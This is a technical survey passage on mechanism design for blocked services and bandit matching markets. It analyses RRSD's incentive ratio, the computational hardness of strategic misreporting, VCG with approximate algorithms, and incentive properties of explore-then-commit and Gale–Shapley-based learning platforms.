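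A weaker bound, that a lie can at most double an agent's reward, does hold for every position in the order. The proof compares the honest schedule with any other schedule the agent could have had. If the other schedule uses service j in round t and the honest one does not, then the honest schedule either has a better service in round t or used j fewer than D_j rounds earlier. In each case, we match the other schedule's use of j with the honest use that prevented it, which is worth at least as much. If both schedules use j in round t, we match those two uses with each other.

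Each honest use has at most two matches, one from the same round and one from the next D_j − 1 rounds, because the other schedule must also wait D_j rounds between uses of j. The honest schedule is therefore worth at least half as much as the other one. Together with the example, this shows that the guarantee RRSD can give for any number of agents is 1/2. The same correction applies to the version for agents who are still learning, because its guarantee relies on the original theorem.

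*Combinatorial Blocking Bandits with Stochastic Delays* (2021) also gives a guarantee of 1/2 for a greedy planner that can always find the best available set of arms. In its setting, the planner can use several arms at once and delays are random.

### How hard is it to find a good lie?

Bishop and colleagues defend the loose guarantee by arguing that the best lie may be too hard to compute. They point out that two hard scheduling problems reduce to the search for the best ranking, so this search is at least as hard as those problems.

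In one of them, pinwheel scheduling, a machine does one task per round and must do task i at least once in every a_i rounds. Suppose each task is a service with a delay of a_i and a reward of 1, and the fractions 1/a_i add up to 1. An agent can then earn 1 in every round only if the pinwheel problem has a solution. If a solution exists, the agent can produce it by ranking the services in the order in which they first appear in it. Delays of 2, 4 and 4 have a solution, but delays of 2, 3 and 6 do not, because a service used every second round and one used every third round will at some point need the same round.

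Recent results have strengthened the evidence that pinwheel scheduling is hard. Basu and colleagues had to rely on an unproved assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard even when the fractions add up to exactly 1. *Pinwheel Scheduling is PSPACE-Complete* (Fotakis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) proves that the general problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The second result does not carry over to blocked services by the same route, because that route requires the fractions to add up to exactly 1, and in that case the problem is only NP-complete.

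However, these results concern the search for a perfect schedule, and an agent can do well with an imperfect one. If no perfect schedule exists, the reduction guarantees only that the agent loses at least one round in every a₁·a₂·…·a_K. With 20 services and delays of about 20, that could be one round in 10²⁶. Kleinberg and Mishra also show that an approximate version of pinwheel scheduling is much easier. For any fixed ε, a polynomial-time algorithm can establish either that no schedule exists or that one exists if every task may wait 1 + ε times as long. (The running time grows so fast as ε shrinks that the algorithm is of theoretical interest only.)

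Although finding the best lie is hard in the worst case, it can be easy in particular cases. An agent with seven services can try all 5,040 rankings in a simulation of RRSD. The worst examples above require no search, since ranking the services by delay produces the best possible schedule.

An agent who lies by ranking services by reward divided by delay does better than an honest agent in the previous section's example, but can do much worse in others. Suppose ten services are worth 1 each and have a delay of 10, while an eleventh is worth 0.11 and has a delay of 1. The eleventh has the highest reward per round of delay, so the lying agent ranks it first and gets it in every round, earning 0.11 per round instead of the 1 it would have earned by being honest.

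Agents may also lack the information they need to gain from lying. *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* notes that the incentive ratio assumes a liar who knows everyone's preferences and can compute the best response. In the paper's experiments, agents gained little on average by lying. Under RRSD, an agent that doesn't yet know its place in the order must consider every schedule it might face.

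The other hard problem is job-interval scheduling, in which a planner tries to complete as many jobs as possible, each in one uninterrupted stretch at a permitted time. Bishop and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether an algorithm could guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum. For jobs with a length, a release time and a deadline, Im, Li and Moseley had already reached 0.6448 in 2020. Armbruster, Grandoni, Tinguely and Wiese later raised this to 3/4. In October 2026, *Coordinating Boundaries* by Tong and Xu reached 13/17, or about 0.76. A month later, *A (12/11 + ε)-Approximation for Nonpreemptive Throughput Maximization* by Cherniavskii, Koshelev and colleagues reached 11/12, or about 0.92. Each of these guarantees can fall short of the stated fraction by an arbitrarily small amount.

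The older algorithm divides time into blocks and chooses the jobs for each block independently. If a job has a 1/h chance of appearing in each of h blocks, it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/h)^h. The newer algorithms recover part of the loss by giving a duplicate job's spare slot to a job that was left out, and by coordinating the choices to reduce duplicates.

These advances do not directly help an agent lie. They cover only jobs of equal worth, and they do not cover jobs with arbitrary lists of permitted intervals, as the older 1 − 1/e result did. The reduction shows that finding the best lie is at least as hard as job scheduling, so a better scheduling algorithm need not produce better lies. But the advances undermine the idea that 1 − 1/e is a natural limit on what an agent could compute. The defence is most convincing for agents with many services and little information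 about their rivals.

### A different 1 − 1/e

The number 1 − 1/e also appears in research on how well a planner can divide items among agents with submodular values, meaning that an extra item adds no more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one it contains. There, 1 − 1/e is a share of the best possible total value and is unrelated to lying.

The standard algorithm, continuous greedy, starts with nothing assigned and raises the probabilities of assigning items to agents in small steps. Each step of size λ closes at least a fraction λ of the remaining gap to the optimum. After 1/λ steps, the gap is at most (1 − λ)^(1/λ) of the optimum, which is about 1/e for small steps. The algorithm then converts the probabilities into a definite allocation without lowering the expected value, so it guarantees about 1 − 1/e of the optimum. Guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard.

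*Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework* (Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal, 2026) extends this result to a planner who has to learn the values. In each round, the planner divides the items and observes only a noisy total reward. The paper's explore-then-commit method tests the allocations that continuous greedy needs to evaluate, then commits to the resulting division. Its regret over T rounds, measured against 1 − 1/e of the optimum, is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the numbers of agents and items.

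These ignored factors are very large. For M agents and N items, the analysis allows for (MN)⁸ evaluations. With two agents and five items, that is 100 million evaluations, but there are only 32 ways to hand out all the items. A planner could test all 32 directly and compete with the true optimum. With two agents, the number of possible allocations exceeds the allowance only when there are at least 55 items.

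The planner in this model observes the reward directly, so agents have nothing to misreport. By contrast, RRSD's incentive ratio limits how much an agent can gain by lying but does not guarantee a high total reward.

### VCG with an approximate optimum

When a planner can charge agents, VCG makes honesty optimal, but only if the planner finds the allocation with the highest total reported value. For many problems, that allocation is too hard to compute. If the planner uses an approximation algorithm and keeps the VCG payment formula, agents may gain by lying.

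Suppose a cluster has two identical machines. Team 1 needs both and values the pair at 1.0. Teams 2 and 3 each need one machine and value it at 0.9. The best allocation serves teams 2 and 3, for a total of 1.8. A greedy planner serves the highest bid first and then any others that still fit, so it serves only team 1, for a total of 1.0.

If team 2 is honest, it gets nothing and pays nothing. If it bids 1.1, the planner serves teams 2 and 3. Without team 2, the greedy planner would have served team 1, so the others would have received 1.0 instead of the 0.9 that team 3 gets now. Team 2 therefore pays 0.1 and keeps 0.8. Under VCG payments, an agent's net gain rises with the total value, so when the planner misses the best allocation, an agent can profit from a lie that leads the planner to choose it. In this example the lie raises the total, but the planner can no longer assume that bids are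 truthful.

In this case, different payments solve the problem. A team never loses its machines by raising its bid, so the greedy rule is monotone, and the planner can charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. For team 2, that price is 1.0, so it would lose 0.1 by bidding 1.1. Honesty is optimal again, although the total remains 1.0.

Many approximation algorithms are not monotone, and then no payments can make them truthful. Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, show how to repair such an algorithm when each agent's private information is a single number and everyone knows the distribution from which it comes. Their method works like this:

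1. For each agent, the planner calculates how its chance of being served depends on its bid, averaged over the other agents' values. It uses this curve to choose intervals of bids on which to even out the chances, so that the resulting curve never falls.
2. If an agent's bid lies in one of these intervals, the planner replaces it with a random draw from the agent's value distribution within that interval.
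3. The planner runs the original algorithm on the resulting bids and charges the payments that fit the new curve.

For example, suppose an agent's value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and the algorithm serves it with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 0.4 respectively. An agent with a value of 3 would do better by claiming 2. The planner therefore treats 2 and 3 as one interval and draws one of them at random whenever the agent bids either. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, which never fall as the value rises. The agent's expected contribution to total value also increases, from 1.00 to 1.07, because some of the service moves from the value of 2 to the value of 3.

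If the agent is honest, the redrawn value has the same distribution as the original one, so the other agents face the same odds as before. The planner can therefore repair each agent's curve separately. The resulting mechanism is BIC, and its expected total value is at least as high as the original algorithm's. A planner who does not know the curves can estimate them by running the algorithm on simulated bids, and can make the resulting loss of value arbitrarily small.

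The method requires independent values and a correct prior. It preserves the algorithm's average performance, but not necessarily its worst-case guarantee. It cannot remove the incentive to lie in RRSD, because each agent has a separate value for every service and the planner cannot charge agents.

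## An exploration phase for agents who rank

RRSD takes one ranking from each agent before the first round, so agents must already know which services suit them. An employer who has never worked with any of the available freelancers cannot rank them. Bishop and colleagues therefore also study agents who learn by using the services. Each time an agent gets a service, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1 with a fixed mean. Only that agent sees the reward. Agents submit rankings to the planner in every round.

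### Bandit RRSD

The mechanism for this setting, bandit RRSD, is a form of explore-then-commit. As before, there are n agents, s services and T rounds. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the mean rewards of any two services for the same agent. The planner does the following:

1. It assigns every service to every agent exactly m = ⌈2 log(2Tsn)/Δ²⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up. In each round, it goes through the remaining assignments in any order and makes each one that is possible.
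2. It assigns nothing until all services are free.
3. It takes one ranking from each agent.
4. It runs RRSD with these rankings until the last round.

The planner ignores all rankings that agents submit before step 3. If it used them to decide who tries what, agents could distort one another's learning. For example, suppose the planner gave agents more trials of the services they ranked highly. An agent could then rank a rival's likely favourite first to block the rival from trying it often enough to rank it correctly. Under bandit RRSD, every agent gets m trials of every service whatever anyone reports. The mechanism is exploration-separated, and an agent's only real decision is its ranking in step 3.

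The drawback is that the planner keeps assigning services that agents already know to be poor. A planner who saw the rewards could stop these trials early, but this one can learn which are poor only from the agents' rankings.

Step 4 of the printed pseudocode repeats serial dictatorship in every round instead of using RRSD. Bishop and colleagues had rejected this approach because it gives agents a motive to lie. The guarantees below are for RRSD.

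### How long the exploration takes

Bishop and colleagues assume that agents are mean-based, which means that they rank services by average observed reward. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m trials misses the true mean by Δ/2 or more with probability at most

2·e^(−mΔ²/2) ≤ 1/(Tsn).

There are sn pairs of agents and services, so all the averages are less than Δ/2 from the true means with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Since the means of any two services differ by at least Δ, every agent then ranks the services correctly.

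To see how many rounds the trials take, suppose that every delay is D rounds, and consider the last trial the planner makes, of service j by agent i. In each earlier round, the planner passed over this trial because agent i already had another service or because service j was unavailable. The agent had another service in at most sm − 1 rounds. Each of the other nm − 1 trials of service j made it unavailable for D rounds. The whole schedule therefore takes at most

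sm + D(nm − 1)

rounds. No schedule can take fewer than sm rounds, because an agent uses one service at a time, or fewer than D(nm − 1) + 1, because trials of the same service must be D rounds apart. The greedy schedule thus takes less than twice as long as the shortest possible one.

Bishop and colleagues get this factor of two from a known result on open-shop scheduling, in which each job must visit several machines in any order. The correspondence is not exact, because a job occupies one machine until it is finished, whereas an agent here can use a second service while the first is still blocked. The direct argument does not need the correspondence.

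If delays differ, the upper bound still holds with D as the longest delay. Since n is at most s, exploration takes on the order of D·s·log(Tsn)/Δ² rounds.

### Regret against the best schedule

Ordinary regret compares a planner with one that repeats the best fixed choice. That is a poor standard when services are blocked. If an agent values two services at 0.5 and 0.4 and both have a delay of 2, repeating the better one yields 0.25 per round, while alternating between them yields 0.45. Bishop and colleagues therefore define the dynamic α-regret as

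α × (total reward of the best feasible schedule) − (expected total reward when agents are honest).

They set α to 1/√s because a planner who sees only rankings cannot guarantee more than about this share of the optimum, even when agents know their preferences.

The proof treats the two phases separately. During exploration, the loss is at most α times what the best schedule would earn in those rounds. Bishop and colleagues take this to be at most 1 per round, so the loss is at most of order

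(1/√s)·D·s·log(Tsn)/Δ² = D·√s·log(Tsn)/Δ².

If all rankings are correct, RRSD earns about 1/√s of the optimum in the second phase and adds no regret. Some ranking is wrong with probability at most 1/T, and the loss in that case is at most nT/√s, so wrong rankings add at most n/√s to the expected regret.

This derivation has two weaknesses. The n agents can together earn up to n per round, not 1, so the bound for the exploration phase needs another factor of n. The second phase also relies on RRSD having distortion of order √s, which does not hold when delays are long. Both problems disappear if α is lowered to (1 − 1/e)/n, which is a share of the optimum that RRSD at least matches over a long horizon. The factor of n in the exploration loss then cancels, and the regret is of order D·s·log(Tsn)/Δ² for any delays.

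### How much an agent can gain by lying

α-IC regret, as defined in the opening section, is α times an agent's reward from its best reporting policy, minus its reward from honest reporting. Both rewards are expected totals when all other agents report honestly, and a reporting policy can use everything the agent has experienced so far. Bishop and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, the incentive ratio they derived for RRSD. An agent earns at most 1 in each exploration round, so they bound that phase's contribution to the regret by α times its length. The second phase contributes only if a ranking is wrong. The resulting bound on the regret is of order D·s·log(Tsn)/Δ².

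As the previous section showed, 1 − 1/e is too high when there are many agents, and the correct ratio is 1/2. With this ratio, the bound can be much smaller. An agent receives the same rewards during exploration whether or not it lies, so it gains nothing by lying in those rounds. In the second phase, if its honest ranking is correct, a lie can at most double its reward. That ranking is wrong with probability at most 1/(Tn), which adds at most 1/(2n) to the regret. The 1/2-IC regret is therefore below 1 for any horizon, and learning by use adds almost nothing to the motive to lie that RRSD already creates.

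### Exploration in a market of five agents

Suppose there are 100,000 rounds, ten services, five agents, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a delay of 2 for every service. Each agent then needs 3,224 trials of each service, so exploration takes at least 32,240 rounds, about a third of the horizon. The planner can achieve this minimum by rotating the agents through five of the services in odd rounds and the other five in even rounds. If it assigns services greedily in an unlucky order, exploration could take up to 64,478 rounds.

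With these numbers, the printed proof gives an upper bound of about 40,800 on the (1 − 1/e)-IC regret, while an agent can earn at most 100,000 in total. Most of the bound comes from exploration rounds, in which a lie changes nothing.

The number of trials grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Over ten million rounds, each pair needs 4,145 trials, and the shortest exploration phase takes 0.4 percent of the rounds.

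The 1/√s guarantee assumes that each agent's values add up to 1, which rules out a gap of 0.1. Ten values at least 0.1 apart add up to at least 4.5, so Δ can be at most 1/45, or about 0.022, if they must add up to 1. Each pair then needs more than 65,000 trials, and exploration takes more than 650,000 rounds, far beyond the horizon. The planner would need about 2.3 million rounds in total to keep exploration to a third of them. In general, Δ is at most 2/(s(s − 1)), so the number of trials per pair grows at least as fast as s⁴. The limit on lying does not depend on the unit-sum assumption.

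### What the planner has to assume

The planner must know Δ and T in advance, but it cannot estimate Δ because it never sees a reward. The definition of Δ also covers services that hardly matter. If an agent's two lowest-ranked services are nearly identical, the planner has to schedule enough trials for every agent to tell services that similar apart.

Rankings need not be perfect, however, because an agent that confuses two services of almost equal value loses little. A planner who doesn't know Δ could give each pair on the order of T^(2/3) trials, which brings the averages within about T^(−1/3) of the true means. Honest rankings are then correct for values very close to the true ones. With α = (1 − 1/e)/n, dynamic regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and market size, and the 1/2-IC regret has the same rate.

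The assumption that agents rank by average reward is harder to relax. An agent that gives more weight to recent experiences, or that starts with firm opinions, may still have the wrong ranking after thousands of trials. It could report that ranking honestly and do badly.

Preferences must also stay fixed, because only one ranking from each agent counts. If a freelancer's work later declines, an employer who ranked them first cannot revise that choice. The planner could ask for new rankings periodically, but an agent might then adjust an early ranking to influence what others learn before the next one. Bishop and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Their model also requires every agent to accept every service during exploration, including ones it would rather avoid.

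### When both sides have preferences

On a labour platform, freelancers also choose among employers. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) studies a market in which n employers learn about K freelancers by hiring them. Each freelancer can do one job per round and has a fixed, known ranking of the employers. If several employers approach the same freelancer, the freelancer works for the highest-ranked of them and the others get nothing. There are no blocking delays.

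The goal in this market is stability rather than the highest total reward. A matching is stable if no employer and freelancer both prefer each other to their current partners. When preferences are known, the Gale–Shapley algorithm of 1962 finds such a matching. Each employer approaches its favourite freelancer, each freelancer provisionally keeps the best offer and rejects the rest, and rejected employers move on to their next choice. Every employer ends up with the best partner it has in any stable matching. Liu and colleagues define an employer's optimal stable regret as the reward it loses relative to this partner. Pessimal stable regret is an easier standard because it uses the employer's worst stable partner instead.

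In their explore-then-commit platform, the planner rotates the employers through all the freelancers h times, takes one ranking from each employer, and keeps the resulting Gale–Shapley matching until the end. A ranking is good enough if it puts no worse freelancer above the employer's best stable partner. If all rankings are good enough, every employer gets its best stable partner or someone better. Let Δ now be the smallest gap, over all employers, between the best stable partner and any worse freelancer. With h of order (log T)/Δ², optimal stable regret is of order K·(log T)/Δ². For five employers, ten freelancers, 100,000 rounds and a gap of 0.1, the recommended h is about 2,850. Unlike bandit RRSD, this platform doesn't need employers to tell their two worst options apart.

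The planner still needs to know Δ, and here an error about a tiny gap can cause a large loss. Suppose employer 1 earns 0.501 with freelancer A and 0.500 with B, employer 2 earns 0.1 with A and 0.9 with B, and both freelancers prefer employer 1. If employer 1 ranks B first by mistake, it loses 0.001 per round, but employer 2 loses 0.8. For this reason, Liu and colleagues cannot guarantee regret of order T^(2/3) when Δ is unknown, although ordinary explore-then-commit has that guarantee.

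The incentives are better than under bandit RRSD. Employers cannot influence the exploration, and no single employer can get a better partner from Gale–Shapley by misreporting. Roth proved this second result in the early 1980s, as did Dubins and Freedman separately. Each employer therefore does best to report the ranking that follows from its current estimates.

### New rankings in every round

Liu and colleagues also propose a platform that doesn't need Δ or T as inputs. In every round, employers rank the freelancers by upper confidence bound, and the planner runs Gale–Shapley on these rankings. Pessimal stable regret is of order nK·log T/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between any two freelancers for the same employer. An example with three employers shows that optimal stable regret can be proportional to T. The table lists everyone's preferences from best to worst.

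| Employer | Prefers | Freelancer | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 3, 1, 2 |

All three employers can have their favourites. But suppose employer 3 overestimates A and ranks A first. It approaches A, who drops employer 1. Employer 1 goes to B, who drops employer 2. Employer 2 goes to A, who drops employer 3. Employer 3 still ends up with C, so it never works with A and never discovers its mistake. Employers 1 and 2 get their second choices in every round.

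Employers who submit new rankings in every round have more ways to manipulate the platform. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the others rank by upper confidence bound (UCB), an employer can gain at most order log T in total over what its best stable partner would give it, whatever strategy it uses. When an employer gets someone better than that partner, the matching is unstable, and at least one other employer belongs to a pair who would both prefer to be matched with each other. That other employer has ranked two freelancers in the wrong order, and an employer using UCB makes each such error only about log T/Δ² times.

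If there is only one stable matching, an honest employer also earns within order log T of its stable partner's value, so it can gain little by lying and the platform is asymptotically truthful. If there are several, an honest employer may end up with its worst stable partner. It is not known whether the employer could gain an amount proportional to T by lying, so the paper's description of the UCB platform as incentive compatible needs this qualification.

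### Manipulation without a platform

*Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) removes the platform. Each employer sees which employer won each freelancer in the previous round, rules out freelancers who were won by an employer they like better, and approaches the remaining freelancer with the highest upper confidence bound. With a small probability, the employer repeats its previous choice instead, which prevents endless cycles of conflict.

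If all freelancers rank the employers the same way, both regret and the most an employer can gain by using another strategy are of order log T. An employer cannot affect those ranked above it, so it can benefit only from their mistakes.

With arbitrary preferences, the bound on pessimal regret grows like (log T)² but depends exponentially on a power of the number of employers. One employer can also gain an amount proportional to T. In the counterexample, employer 3 ranks freelancer A first, then C, then B, and its only stable partner is C. Employer 1 likes A best, and employer 2 likes B best. Freelancer A prefers employer 2, then 1, then 3; B prefers 3, then 2, then 1; and C prefers 3, then 1, then 2. Once the others have learned their preferences, employer 3 can repeat the three rounds in the following table, which leaves out the occasional random repeats.

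| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 3 | Gets B | Gets C | Gets A |
| Employer 2 | Tries B, loses | Gets A | Gets B |
| Employer 1 | Gets A | Tries A, loses | Tries B, loses |

Employer 3 pushes employer 2 towards A by taking B in round 1. Employer 1 then avoids A in round 3 because A has just worked for an employer it prefers to employer 1, so employer 3 can hire A unopposed. If A is worth 0.9 to employer 3, C 0.5 and B 0.4, employer 3 earns an average of 0.6 per round instead of 0.5. Employer 1 now gets its stable partner in only one round out of three.

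### Learning within the matching algorithm

An employer can also manipulate a mechanism by pretending to be still learning. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (Kong and Li, 2024) shows this for an explore-then-commit method with nearly optimal regret. Exploration ends only when every employer has signalled that it knows its ranking. If an employer's stable partner is the freelancer it likes least, it can withhold the signal forever and keep rotating through freelancers it prefers. The other employers then never reach a stable matching, so their regret is proportional to T.

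Their alternative, AETDA, builds the learning into the steps of Gale–Shapley. It also allows many-to-one matching, in which several employers can share one freelancer. Each employer rotates through the freelancers who are still open to it until one freelancer's confidence interval lies entirely above all the others. It then reports that freelancer as its favourite and stays there. If an employer the freelancer prefers takes its place, it resumes rotating among the remaining freelancers. The planner does not need to know Δ, and no employer has to wait for the others to finish learning. With n employers, K freelancers and a total capacity of C jobs per round, optimal stable regret is of order n·min(n, K)·C·log T/Δ². That is about nC times the best bounds for methods that employers can manipulate.

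Kong and Li prove that no employer can get a better final partner by misreporting if the others follow the rules. Naming a false favourite is equivalent to lying in Gale–Shapley, which cannot get the employer a better partner. Withholding a favourite for a while is equivalent to entering Gale–Shapley late, which does not change the final matching.

However, this guarantee does not cover the total reward, and an employer may prefer never to settle on a final partner. Suppose that in the market from the first table of preferences, employer 3 truly likes A best, valuing A at 0.9 and C at 0.3. If it is honest, the chain of rejections described there leaves it with C, for 0.3 per round. If it never names a favourite, employer 1 settles on A and employer 2 on B. B is then closed to employer 3, but A prefers employer 3 to employer 1 and accepts it whenever its turn comes. In every three rounds,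 employer 3 gets A once, C once and nothing once, for an average of 0.4. Its gain from lying is therefore proportional to T.

*Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners* (Cen and Shah, 2022) extends these markets with costs and payments between matched agents. With suitable payments, a platform can keep every matching stable and achieve low optimal regret for everyone, which the UCB platform of Liu and colleagues could not guarantee. Cen and Shah assume that agents report their upper confidence bounds honestly and do not study whether agents would want to.

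In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) study matched agents who play a zero-sum game. Agents learn the payoffs of these games and rank possible partners by how much they expect to win. The planner again runs Gale–Shapley on optimistic estimates. Regret, measured by the smallest subsidy that would keep agents from leaving their partners or changing their strategies, grows like √T up to logarithmic factors. The paper explicitly assumes that agents report truthfully to the platform, so the result does not cover an agent who misstates its ranking to get a weaker opponent.
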